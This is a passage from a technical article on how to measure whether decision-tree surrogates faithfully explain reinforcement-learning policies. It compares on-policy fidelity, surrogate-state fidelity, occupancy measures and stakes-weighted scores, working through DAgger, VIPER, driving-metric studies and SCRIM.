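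Qian and Zhao, who extended SILVER to Atari games, and the later *ReShap* both define fidelity as the percentage of states in a set S on which the explanation agrees with the policy, and credit the definition to Li and colleagues. But they also use S for the set of all possible states. Taken literally, the definition would give equal weight to every screen that MsPacman could display, and nobody could compute that score. In practice S has to be a sample, and the score depends on which states are sampled.

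Qian and Zhao average their scores over 100 episodes but do not say whether the policy or the surrogate was playing. If it was the surrogate, their figures are surrogate-state fidelity. They also fitted their surrogates to only 36 states in MsPacman, one for each pair of its nine actions, and 153 in RoadRunner, which has 18 actions. They chose states on the boundaries between groups, so the surrogates were fitted to borderline cases but tested on whole episodes. Agreement as low as 54.7% is therefore not surprising.

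*ReShap* instead fits its surrogates to every state that the policy visits in 1,000 episodes, which is much closer to the on-policy default. But it describes no held-out episodes, and its scores are hard to interpret without knowing which states they were measured on. A fully grown tree would agree with a deterministic policy on 100% of its training states, yet the lunar-lander tree discussed earlier agreed on only 78.0%. Either something limited the tree's growth or the team tested it on other states. The printed trees are also cut to a depth of three, but the fidelity scores are for the full trees, so the fidelity of the printed trees is unknown and probably lower.

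The single-action recordings that left gaps in *ReShap*'s logistic-regression results are the extreme case of the steering problem. One policy took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states of MsPacman, and another did so in all 278,159 states of RoadRunner. Each fitted tree is a single leaf. *ReShap* says the MsPacman group "carries no information". The corrected score is undefined for these recordings, because F₀ is 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. The paper calls these runs deterministic, which normally means that the policy always took its most likely action. If the same policies sampled their actions in deployment, the recordings might contain several actions to explain.

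### What the score implies about other states

Readers often have only a published on-policy score but care about a different distribution of states, ν. The score does give a limit. Let ε be the average loss under μ, and let C be the largest value of ν(s)/μ(s) over all states. Then the average loss under ν is

Σ ν(s) ℓ(s) = Σ [ν(s)/μ(s)] μ(s) ℓ(s) ≤ C Σ μ(s) ℓ(s) = Cε.

The bound is useful for mild shifts. Suppose the drones move to a busier site where no state is more than three times as common as in the recordings. With an on-policy loss of 0.021, the loss at the new site is at most 0.063, so fidelity is at least 93.7%.

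For a region that the policy visits with frequency p, ν is μ restricted to that region and rescaled to sum to 1. The ratio ν(s)/μ(s) is then 1/p inside the region and 0 outside it, so the average loss in the region is at most ε/p. If the drones spend 10% of their time near other drones, the loss there is at most 0.21 and fidelity is at least 79%. If they spend 1% of their time there, the bound is 2.1. Action mismatch cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, and the tree could be wrong in every state there and still score 97.9% overall. The same is true of any region with a frequency of ε or less. To guarantee 90% fidelity in a region that the policy visits 1% of the time, the overall score would have to be at least 99.9%.

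No better bound exists without more information, because all the disagreements could fall inside the region. If the original recordings are available, measuring agreement in the region directly is better than relying on the bound, although a rarely visited region may need extra sampling.

Farooq and Iqbal's safety results depend on states of this kind. They used their trees to calculate a collision probability of 0.3%. The moments just before a collision must be a tiny share of the recorded states, far below the 2.1% where the trees and networks disagree, so the 97.9% fidelity score cannot show that the trees behave like the networks in those moments. Farooq and Iqbal therefore also simulated the original networks, and found that the safety figures differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points. This check supports their collision claim much more than the fidelity score does.

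If ν includes states that the policy never visits, even a perfect on-policy score gives no bound. A surrogate that controls the agent can easily reach such states.

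## When should agreement be checked on the states the surrogate would reach?

When a surrogate takes over from the policy, its own actions decide which states come next. Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right. The network would correct it with a gentle push, but the tree applies the same push to every state in that leaf, and here that push is too strong. The pole swings past vertical and leans left at a speed it never reaches under the network's control. The tree's training data contain no such state, so its next push is more likely to be wrong, and another wrong push takes the cart even further from the states in those data.

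*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound in this way and that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the episode's length. The rapid switching of Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree is a mild case. On the network's recorded states, the tree's pushes rose and fell with the network's.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the episode length

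Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy and surrogate are both deterministic. Let ε_t be the probability that they disagree at step t when the policy is in control, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the episode. If the loss is action mismatch, on-policy fidelity is 1 − ε.

Now imagine running both models from the same start with the same random events. Their episodes are identical until the first disagreement, and the chance that this happens at step t is at most ε_t. After that we know nothing about the surrogate's behaviour, so we assume the worst, which is that each of the T − t + 1 remaining steps costs 1 more than it would have under the policy. Writing J for the expected total cost,

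J(π̂) − J(π) ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil.

The table below applies this to a cart-pole policy that always balances for 1,000 steps. The surrogate has the same small chance of disagreeing with the policy at every step, and any disagreement makes the pole fall.

| On-policy fidelity | Average steps balanced | Steps lost | T²ε |
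|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 901 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 632 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 952 | 48 | 100 |

The bound is uninformative in the top two rows because the surrogate cannot lose more than 1,000 steps. In the last row, doubling the episode to 2,000 steps nearly quadruples the loss, from 48 steps to 187.

Mistakes can compound even when none of them is fatal. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. By the paper's formula, a model that errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item can make about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it relies on its own predictions.

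They also prove a bound that uses the surrogate's states. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the policy takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε̂ be the rate of disagreement over the states the surrogate visits. The extra cost is then at most uTε̂. The bound holds because an episode that the policy controls throughout can be turned into one that the surrogate controls by handing over one more of the T steps at a time. Each handover affects one action, in a state the surrogate has reached, and adds nothing to the cost if the models agree there and at most u if they don't.

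Suppose ε̂, the rate of disagreement on the surrogate's states, is 0.01%, and the policy can recover from any wrong push with a loss u of at most 5. Over 1,000 steps, the surrogate then loses at most 0.5. The same rate of disagreement on the policy's states guarantees only that the surrogate loses at most 100. But if one wrong push can drop the pole, u may be as large as 1,000, in which case both bounds are 100. Agreement on the surrogate's states is therefore a much stronger guarantee of performance in tasks where the policy can recover from mistakes.

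### How DAgger collects the surrogate's states

Ross and colleagues' method for training on these states is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to a surrogate, it works as follows:

1. Run the policy, record its states and actions, and fit a surrogate to them.
2. Let the surrogate control the agent, and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the policy for the action it would take in each of those states, and add the results to the data.
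4. Fit a new surrogate to all the data so far, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the researcher keeps the surrogate that does best in validation. The policy can choose some of the actions in early rounds, because a poor early surrogate may reach states that a better one never would.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which a human supplied the correct steering. A controller trained only on the human's laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it learned from, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely included examples of recovering. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Mario game, a controller trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never demonstrated how to get free.

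Human labels are expensive, which limits how often people can use DAgger. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts the cost per labelled state and proves that a variant of DAgger can beat ordinary imitation when mistakes are easy to recover from. But researchers who are explaining a network can query it as often as they like, so their main burden is running the surrogate in a simulator.

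In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared DAgger with behaviour cloning, which fits the surrogate only to the policy's own episodes. They distilled trained networks into roughly 40,000 smaller policies, including linear models, decision trees and small neural networks. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. Both methods had the same data budgets of 50,000 or 100,000 recorded steps. They ran each small policy for 100 episodes and rescaled its reward so that a random agent scored 0 and the original network scored 1.

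DAgger did better than behaviour cloning on the control tasks and the robots, but the team did not try behaviour cloning on Atari. Kohler and colleagues think this is probably because DAgger trains on the states the small policy will visit. There is good evidence that DAgger produces better replacements, although the averages mix all the model types, so they don't isolate the benefit for decision trees. The evidence that it produces better explanations is much weaker, because the team measured reward and not agreement. DAgger may even make a tree with few leaves less faithful on the states the original policy visits, because leaves the tree uses to recover from its own mistakes are not available to represent the policy's routine behaviour.

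### What later theory changed

The T²ε bound long served as an argument for DAgger over behaviour cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that learning from the policy's own episodes does not inherently lead to quadratic growth. They fit the imitator by maximising the probability it gives to the recorded actions, and assume that some model in the class being fitted matches the policy exactly. If the policy is deterministic and the imitator uses the same parameters at every step, the expected loss of return is proportional to the largest possible return, with no further dependence on T. Under these assumptions, DAgger cannot improve on behaviour cloning in general. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators' loss of return did not grow with episode length.

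The proof relies on q, the share of episodes that contain at least one disagreement, which deserves wider use as a measure of fidelity. For deterministic models, q is the same whether the policy or the surrogate is in control, because the two produce the same episode until they first disagree. We can therefore estimate q from ordinary recordings of the policy. If returns cannot be negative and the largest possible return is R, the surrogate's expected return is at most qR below the policy's. A tree that matches every action in 95% of held-out episodes will lose at most about 5% of the largest possible return when it takes control.

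A per-step score gives a much weaker guarantee because it doesn't measure how the disagreements are spread across episodes. With episodes of 100 steps and 99% on-policy fidelity, the disagreements could take up every step of 1% of the episodes or occur once in every episode, so q could be 1% or 100%.

The class rarely contains the policy when the model is an explanation, because a small tree usually cannot copy a network exactly. Foster and colleagues point out that if even the best model in the class disagrees with the policy at a rate of ε, the loss of return can again be of order RTε, which is T²ε when each step is worth up to 1. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the same problem for models that predict the next item in a sequence. They prove that when no model in the class is perfect, any training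 objective of this type can produce a model that is worse than the best in the class by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the sequence length. The older warning therefore still applies to small, readable surrogates.

When actions are continuous, a surrogate almost never matches the policy's action exactly, so ε is close to 1 even for an excellent surrogate and the T²ε bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which a small average distance between actions is not enough either. An imitator can have a small error on the expert's states, but its error in control grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T until it reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

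This happens even though the systems are stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away quickly both when the expert acts and when nobody does. The construction uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other system, and it is impossible to tell from the recordings which system produced them. An imitator that copies the recorded actions well will therefore fail badly in at least one of the two. In the team's simulations, sending no control signal eventually worked better than any learned imitator.

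The theorem covers smooth imitators, so it does not apply directly to an ordinary tree, whose output jumps from leaf to leaf. It also assumes that nobody can run the imitator or query the expert during training. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's recorded states are spread widely enough, which supports Al-Tamari and Kadour's decision to add noise while recording.

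### Three ways to measure agreement with the surrogate in control

Surrogate-state fidelity is the general formula with d_π̂ as the evaluation distribution and equal weights:

F = 1 − E[ℓ(π̂(s), π(s))], with s drawn from d_π̂.

To estimate agreement on the states the surrogate would reach, we let the surrogate alone control the agent for a few hundred episodes, query the policy in every state, and compare the two actions.

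We can also give the surrogate control for a limited time. Draw a starting state s₀ from the policy's own episodes, let the surrogate act for k steps, and compare the models in the state s_k that it reaches:

A_k = 1 − E[ℓ(π̂(s_k), π(s_k))].

A₀ is on-policy fidelity, and plotting A_k against k shows how quickly agreement decays. Some runs will end before step k, for instance because the pole falls. Leaving them out would make the surrogate look more faithful than it is, so a report should also state how many runs ended early.

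*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) uses a similar handover but measures task performance. The tree controls the agent from the start of the episode until the tree's decisions reach a leaf, and then the original policy finishes the episode. In a grid-world task, performance fell as the trees were allowed to grow deeper, probably because deeper trees stayed in control for longer. Using the same k for every tree would remove this difference in time in control.

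The remaining option is to compare the two models' occupancy measures, the frequencies of their state-action pairs. The policy's is ρ_π(s, a) = d_π(s) π(a|s), and the surrogate's has the same form. Bewley mentions the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. Total variation is easier to interpret:

Δ = ½ Σ |ρ_π̂(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)|,

with the sum running over all state-action pairs. It ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap.

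Suppose the policy pushes gently when the pole is upright and hard when it leans, while the surrogate always pushes gently. The surrogate corrects a lean more slowly, so the pole spends more time leaning.

| State and action | Policy in control | Surrogate in control |
|---|---|---|
| Upright, gentle push | 90% | 60% |
| Leaning, hard push | 10% | 0% |
| Leaning, gentle push | 0% | 40% |

On-policy fidelity is 90%, surrogate-state fidelity is 60%, and the occupancy difference is ½(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.4.

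Surrogate-state fidelity can also greatly overstate how similarly the surrogate and the policy behave. Suppose a surrogate driving a car makes one wrong turn at step 50 of a 1,000-step episode and spends the rest of the episode in a ditch. If the policy would also output "accelerate" in the ditch, the two models agree on the other 999 steps, and surrogate-state fidelity is 99.9%. But the policy would have spent the last 950 steps on the road, so the occupancy difference is about 0.95.

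With only a few state variables, we can estimate occupancy by dividing the states into bins and counting. With many variables, we can train a classifier to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the surrogate's. Given equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier is right with probability ½ + Δ/2, or 70% in the cart-pole example. A weak classifier will make the policy and surrogate look more alike than they are.

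### Forecasts, simulators and replacements

Someone who uses a surrogate to forecast the policy's behaviour needs it to be right for several steps in a row. The drone trees disagree with the policy 2.1% of the time. If those disagreements were independent, a tree would predict 10 consecutive actions correctly 81% of the time and 50 consecutive actions 35% of the time. Real disagreements cluster, so the true figures are probably higher. For deterministic models, we can count the runs of correct predictions directly in the policy's recordings, for the same reason that we can estimate q from them. To measure the error in forecasts that aren't fully correct, we have to run both models from the same starting states and measure the distance between the states they reach after k steps, where k is the length of the forecast.

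A surrogate can also serve as a simulator. For example, a company might test a new warehouse layout with a fast, readable surrogate for its robots' policy. The surrogate then needs to visit the same places and do the same things there as often as the robots do, which can be checked by comparing occupancy. If the occupancy difference is 0.02, the share of time spent in any kind of state differs by at most 2 percentage points. That bound is too coarse for rare events such as collisions, so the company should count those separately under the policy and the surrogate.

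When the surrogate will replace the policy, return is still the main test. Agreement on the states the surrogate reaches helps explain a poor return, because it shows where the surrogate first departs from what the policy would have done. It also matters, whatever the return, when the replacement must behave in ways operators find familiar.

### What if the policy never visits those states?

Surrogate-state fidelity assumes that the policy's action is worth copying in every state. That was reasonable for the expert in the Mario experiment, a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could work out a sensible move from anywhere. A neural network learns from experience, so if it rarely or never encountered a situation in training, such as being right against an obstacle, its output there is an extrapolation that training never corrected. Whether a tree matches that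 output doesn't show how accurately the tree describes what the network does in practice.

Bewley applies this objection to VIPER, a version of DAgger that gives extra weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. The VIPER paper analysed a tree trained partly on states the tree itself reached, and drew conclusions about the network's stability and robustness. Bewley doubts these conclusions unless the states the tree reaches are representative of those the network reaches.

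The objection is strongest for states far from the policy's experience. Policies usually explore during training, so a network that now keeps the pole upright may have recovered from thousands of steep leans. Its responses to those leans are learned behaviour, and a gust of wind could make them relevant again. A sensible compromise is to split the surrogate's states by whether they resemble the policy's recordings, including recordings from training if they exist. A surrogate-state fidelity of 85% might consist of 95% agreement on the four-fifths of states that are familiar and 45% on the rest, in which case the 95% describes the policy much better than the overall figure.

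Keeping k small also limits the problem, because a few steps of surrogate control rarely lead far from the policy's usual states. Comparing occupancy avoids it, since that never requires querying the policy in a state it doesn't visit, but an occupancy difference does not identify which action caused the surrogate to diverge from the policy.

### Can recordings predict what happens in control?

Sometimes it isn't safe to let the surrogate take control, so only recordings are available. Two studies of self-driving cars tested how well the errors of models that imitate an expert driver, measured on recordings, predict driving quality, which is a form of return. Neither study measured whether the models behaved like the expert once in control. A model could drive well in a different style from the expert's, and so succeed in these studies but fail as an explanation. The equivalent test for surrogates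 would correlate on-policy fidelity with surrogate-state fidelity or occupancy difference across many surrogates of one policy.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer a simulated car and tested each at 11 points during training. They measured each model's steering error on recordings of the expert, then had it attempt 25 trips. The correlations below are for a town and weather absent from the training data and exclude the half of the models with the largest errors.

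| Recordings | Error measure | Correlation with success rate (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera | Squared error | 0.39 |
| Front camera, with noise added to the driving | Squared error | 0.54 |
| Front and two side cameras | Squared error | 0.77 |
| Front camera | Absolute error | 0.61 |
| Front camera | Wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Front camera | Share of errors that are large relative to the expert's steering | 0.64 |

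The side cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so they show roughly what a model would see if the car had turned off course. The added noise produces examples of recovery. Both improve the correlation, which fits the theory of compounding error, because both bring the test closer to the states a model reaches through its own mistakes. Changing the error measure helped almost as much as adding the cameras. A few large misses dominate squared error, while the better measures depend more on how often the model is wrong. Weighting errors by the car's speed didn't improve the correlation further.

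Two of the models had similar errors on the recordings, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. The model that crashed had made a large, brief error in a turn, which barely affected its average error. Codevilla and colleagues also checked whether the error measures could pick the best driver from small groups of models. Squared error succeeded in 6 of 12 cases, and the measure in the table's last row succeeded in 10.

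Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, ran a similar test with 82 models on longer and busier routes. Their main outcome was a driving score that multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The correlation for choosing between left, straight and right was 0.22, down from 0.65 in Codevilla and colleagues' study, and the correlation for relative error was 0.56, down from 0.64. The studies differ in too many ways for this to be a direct replication. In particular, the models in the earlier study controlled only the steering, while the expert controlled the speed. But the drop suggests that a measure that works on simple routes may not work on harder ones.

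Aich and colleagues then gave more weight to errors where the model was uncertain. They ran each model several times on the same input with random parts of the network switched off, and used the variance of the predictions as the weight w(s). The correlation with the driving score rose to 0.69, which is 0.08 above the best earlier measure. Estimating uncertainty from several separately trained models raised it to 0.80.

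The gain of 0.08 will be overstated if the team tuned the formula's adjustable weights on the same 82 models. The gain could also come from the way the team created some of those models, because switching off parts of a network during driving could make a model both more variable and a worse driver. A further test makes this second explanation less likely. When every model used the same weights, taken from a single network, the correlation was still 0.67 or 0.73, depending on the network. On physical vehicles, uncertainty weighting gave the best predictions in short, controlled scenarios, but unweighted absolute error predicted the driving score better on longer outdoor routes with a radio-controlled car.

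## How can the measure favour states where a wrong action is costly?

The uncertainty weights in the driving study favour states where a model is uncertain which action to take, but a mistake in those states does not always matter. For example, the model may be uncertain which of two empty lanes a car should take when either will do. To favour states where a mistake has serious consequences, we need an estimate of what each action leads to, which the policy's Q-values provide.

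### Regret and stakes

Suppose that in some state the controller can push the cart in three ways: gently left (Q-value 900), firmly left (890) or right (40). The policy pushes gently left, so V(s), the expected return if the policy acts as usual, is 900.

Regret is the return that the surrogate's action would lose if the policy took over again afterwards:

regret(s) = V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s)).

A surrogate that pushes firmly left has a regret of 10, and one that pushes right has a regret of 860. The stakes of a state are the return that the worst available action would lose:

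stakes(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a.

The stakes here are 860, whatever the surrogate does. Consequence-weighted fidelity puts them into the general formula as the weight, with action mismatch as the loss:

F = 1 − Σ stakes(s) 1[π̂(s) ≠ π(s)] / Σ stakes(s),

where 1[…] is 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. A surrogate that pushes firmly left now pays the full 860, just like one that pushes right. Weighted mismatch still measures whether the surrogate predicts the policy's action, but high-stakes states count for more. Regret measures only how good the surrogate's action is.

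Regret never exceeds stakes times mismatch, so perfect consequence-weighted fidelity rules out positive regret in the sampled states. But low regret does not imply high fidelity, and regret can even be negative. If the policy pushed right in this state and the surrogate pushed gently left, the regret would be 40 − 900 = −860, and the surrogate would score better because it fails to show the policy's mistake.

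### Why total regret equals lost return

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which introduced VIPER, proves that the return lost by replacing the policy with the surrogate equals the expected total regret over an episode controlled by the surrogate. This follows from the handover argument in the previous section, because each extra step under the surrogate's control changes the expected return by the regret at that step. The earlier bound, uTε̂, treated every mistake as if it lost the maximum amount of return, u, while regret measures how much return each mistake actually loses.

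Average regret over the surrogate's states therefore measures the same thing as return. It helps find the states where the losses arise, but the total does not measure agreement with the policy.

The result also depends on using the surrogate's states. Suppose a drone's policy flies to its charger when the battery falls to 30%, while the surrogate always keeps working. In the policy's recordings, the battery never falls much below 30%, and one more step of work adds almost no regret if the policy then takes over. Average regret over those states is therefore close to zero, yet a drone controlled by the surrogate would run out of power in mid-air. The large regret occurs at the last moment when the charger is still within reach, which the policy's recordings don't include.

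### How VIPER uses the stakes

VIPER adds one step to DAgger's loop. Before fitting each tree, it draws a new dataset from the states collected so far, with probability proportional to their stakes. A state with stakes of 860 appears about 86 times as often as one with stakes of 10. On average, this has the same effect as weighting the loss by the stakes. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 episodes each.

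The method uses stakes instead of regret because stakes depend only on the state. A researcher can compute them once and leave the tree-fitting algorithm unchanged, whereas regret depends on which action each candidate tree would choose. The method's performance guarantee needs a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so for trees it is a heuristic.

When a policy comes without Q-values for individual actions, as many do, Bastani and colleagues substitute log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability the policy gives each action. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) used the gap between the policy's scores for its two favourite actions, because its policy was trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns no Q-values. Both substitutes measure how decisive the policy is. With two actions, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give log-based stakes of 3.9, while 0.6 and 0.4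 give 0.4. If the policy is very decisive about a trivial choice, such as which empty lane to use, that state will still get a large weight.

### A surrogate that errs almost everywhere and loses almost nothing

Bastani and colleagues motivate their method with an example that also shows the danger of using regret to judge explanations. In a version with concrete numbers, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 19 squares and has 30 steps. An opening in the floor of the second square from the left leads to a prize of 30. The last square on the right holds a prize of 29.5, and the last square on the left is a dead end. An illegal move, such as stepping down where there is no opening, ends the episode. Under the policy, the agent walks left to the opening, steps down and collects 30.

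One surrogate always goes left and misses the opening, while another always goes right. Each makes 10 decisions before its episode ends, and the table gives its score on the squares it visits.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |
| Decisions that match the policy's | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Plain fidelity | 90% | 10% |
| Total regret | 30 | 0.5 |
| Total weighted mismatch | 30 | 270 |
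| Consequence-weighted fidelity | 89% | 0% |

The surrogate that always goes left makes one mistake, at the opening, and loses all the reward as a result. The other surrogate's first eight steps are all wrong but lose no reward, because the policy could still turn round and reach the larger prize in time. Only the ninth step, onto the square with the smaller prize, reduces the reward, by 0.5.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that regret ranks the two surrogates correctly and plain mismatch does not. Their conclusion holds if the surrogate will replace the policy. But "always right" is a bad explanation of the policy, because a reader would conclude that the policy heads for the right-hand prize when it walks the other way.

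VIPER's weighted mismatch agrees with plain mismatch here, so the example supports regret but not VIPER's weights. Since an illegal move ends the episode with nothing, the stakes are 30 in nine of the ten squares that each surrogate visits, and the weights barely differ between squares. If we computed the stakes over legal moves only, they would be 30 at the opening, 0.5 just before the right-hand prize, and zero elsewhere. Total weighted mismatch for the two surrogates would then be 30 and 0.5, the same as regret. It is better to leave out of the minimum any action that no sensible surrogate would choose.

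### Does weighting produce better trees?

Bastani and colleagues trained trees to play Pong with VIPER and with unweighted DAgger, then compared the smallest tree from each method that reached a given score. The score is points won minus points lost, and 21 is perfect.

| Score reached | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

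"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" suggests that VIPER's trees are smaller because they concentrate on critical states. This is plausible for Pong, where the paddle's position matters most just before the ball arrives. The VIPER team wanted smaller trees so that they could formally verify the trees' behaviour.

Later comparisons are less favourable. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared VIPER with trees fitted in a similar way but without the weights. The figures are average returns over 25 test episodes, and higher is better.

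| Task | Tree depth | Unweighted | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5 | 446 | 457 |
| Cart-pole | 8 | 476 | 480 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) | 5 | −97 | −77 |
| Acrobot | 8 | −75 | −75 |
| Lunar lander | 5 | −197 | −200 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −150 | −169 |

The differences are mostly small, and some are positive while others are negative, as in five grid-world tasks. But this study's networks were trained with PPO, so the weights were probably based on a substitute for Q-values.

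Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, contradict the Pong result directly. In their version of Pong, weighted and unweighted trees with the same number of nodes performed about equally well. They suggest three possible reasons: the Q-values may have been poor, their trees could compare two features in a single question, and they limited the number of leaves where VIPER limits depth. Their formula for the weight suggests another. As written, it is the average Q-value minus the smallest, not V(s) minus the smallest. If one action is worth 900 and two others are worth 40, that weight is 287. If two actions are worth about 900 and only one is worth 40, it rises to 570, although the policy now has less need to be precise. VIPER's weight is 860 in both cases. (The formula may simply be loose notation for V(s).)

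The larger 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues, which distilled about 40,000 policies, had mixed results with weighting. Weighting gave the best average reward on Atari games, where the original networks learned Q-values directly. Unweighted DAgger did best on classic control tasks, but it also imitated PPO networks and the weighted version did not, so the difference may not come from the weighting. The team did not test weighting on the simulated robots. The Atari comparison is fairer, but it includes only five repetitions of each method.

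The choice of weights seems to matter more when several agents must coordinate. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fits a tree to each member of a team. A simple extension of VIPER computes each agent's stakes assuming its teammates follow their original policies, while MAVIPER averages the stakes over all the actions the teammates might take. Suppose two drones approach a doorway and the other drone's policy always gives way. The simple version assigns little danger to flying ahead, while MAVIPER includes the cases where the other drone flies ahead too. In a game where two defenders must cover two targets, replacing MAVIPER's weights with the simple ones made the team perform worse. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025), weights based on the whole team's actions also beat independent weights in a navigation task and, by a smaller margin, in traffic control.

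All of these studies measured reward, so they show whether stakes are useful for fitting a replacement, but not whether to use them when evaluating an explanation. If a reviewer mainly needs to know what the policy does in dangerous states, those states should count for more in the score, even if reweighting the training data never improves a tree.

### Do people judge a policy better from its critical states?

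Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used stakes to choose which examples of a policy's behaviour to show to people. They call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where t is a threshold. This score is higher when good actions are scarce. With Q-values of 900, 40 and 40 it is 573, and with 900, 890 and 40 it is 290.

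They also consider counting a state as critical if the policy's action probabilities have low entropy, meaning they are concentrated on a few actions. This requires no Q-values, and it makes sense for policies trained with a bonus for acting randomly, because such a policy should favour a few actions only where the choice matters. Without the bonus, a policy may be nearly deterministic everywhere, and every state would look critical. Even with the bonus, they found Q-values more reliable. If the environment clips extreme actions, for example, a policy can collect the bonus by varying its output in ways that have no effect.

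In their main experiment, 60 people judged two policies that steer a car along a simulated highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640 steps, but failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. A third of the participants saw ten critical states for each policy. To choose these states, the team recorded 10,000 steps, took the most critical 10%, grouped them into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. The other participants saw either a one-minute drive or random states.

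Participants then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no such difference. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. This is modest evidence, since the study had two policies and 20 people per group. But the policies had almost the same crash rate, so the result suggests that a few high-stakes examples can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in an average.

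The participants saw the policy's real actions. If they had seen a surrogate's predictions instead, errors in those ten states could have misled them badly, but would barely have lowered a plain fidelity score.

### What if the surrogate's errors are small?

When actions are continuous, VIPER's weight has the same weakness as in the corridor, because the worst possible action may be far from anything a reasonable surrogate would do. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, address this with a score called SCRIM. It is the largest loss of return that a small change to the action can cause:

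C(s) = Q(s, a*) − min Q(s, a* + δ), with no part of δ larger than ε,

where a* is the expert's action and ε is the largest error allowed. A robot reaching across empty space scores near zero, because it can correct a slightly wrong movement later. The same error just before it grips a hammer can make it drop the hammer.

To estimate the score, the team trains an imitator and freezes it. They then train an adversary network to make the imitator fail by adding small disturbances to its actions, and a critic to estimate how likely failure is. For each state in the expert's demonstrations, they add the adversary's disturbance to the expert's action and record how much the critic's estimate rises.

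They tested the score by using it as a training weight. The table shows how often the resulting robot policies succeeded in 100 attempts at each simulated task. "Q-value gap" is Huang and colleagues' score, and "Q-value variance" measures how much the Q-values vary across random actions.

| Weights | Stacking cubes | Turning a tap | Inserting a peg | Hammering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
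| Equal | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| Q-value gap | 74% | 33% | 10% | 67% | 46.0% |
| Q-value variance | 77% | 44.6% | 10% | 65% | 49.2% |
| SCRIM | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |

Ciftci and colleagues argue that the Q-based scores do worse because they need accurate Q-values for every action, including ones the robot would never take. In a hammering demonstration, those scores peaked during contact, while SCRIM peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle. On a real robot arm, SCRIM weights raised successes out of 25 from 14 to 19 for stacking cubes and from 14 to 22 for hanging tape on a hook.

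The gains in the table are probably somewhat too large, because the team tried several values of ε and several degrees of weighting for two of the tasks, and the table contains the best result for each. With other values of ε, stacking succeeded 73% to 83% of the time, still above 68%, but turning the tap succeeded only 37% to 42% of the time, about the same as with equal weights.

When the team trained the cube-stacking imitator with equal weights, its errors tended to be larger in the more critical states. Giving those states more weight reduced the errors there. An unweighted average would therefore have understated how badly the imitator trained with equal weights did in critical states.

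They also checked whether the score picks out the right states by letting the adversary disturb only a few steps. Disturbing the 5% of cube-stacking steps with the highest scores cut the success rate by 13 percentage points, against 6 points for a random 5%. In the hammer task, disturbing the highest-scoring 10% of steps cut it by 20 points, against 1 point for a random 10%. Random noise of the same size in the high-scoring states had almost no effect. SCRIM therefore measures vulnerability to the worst small error, and an ordinary surrogate's errors may be much less harmful.

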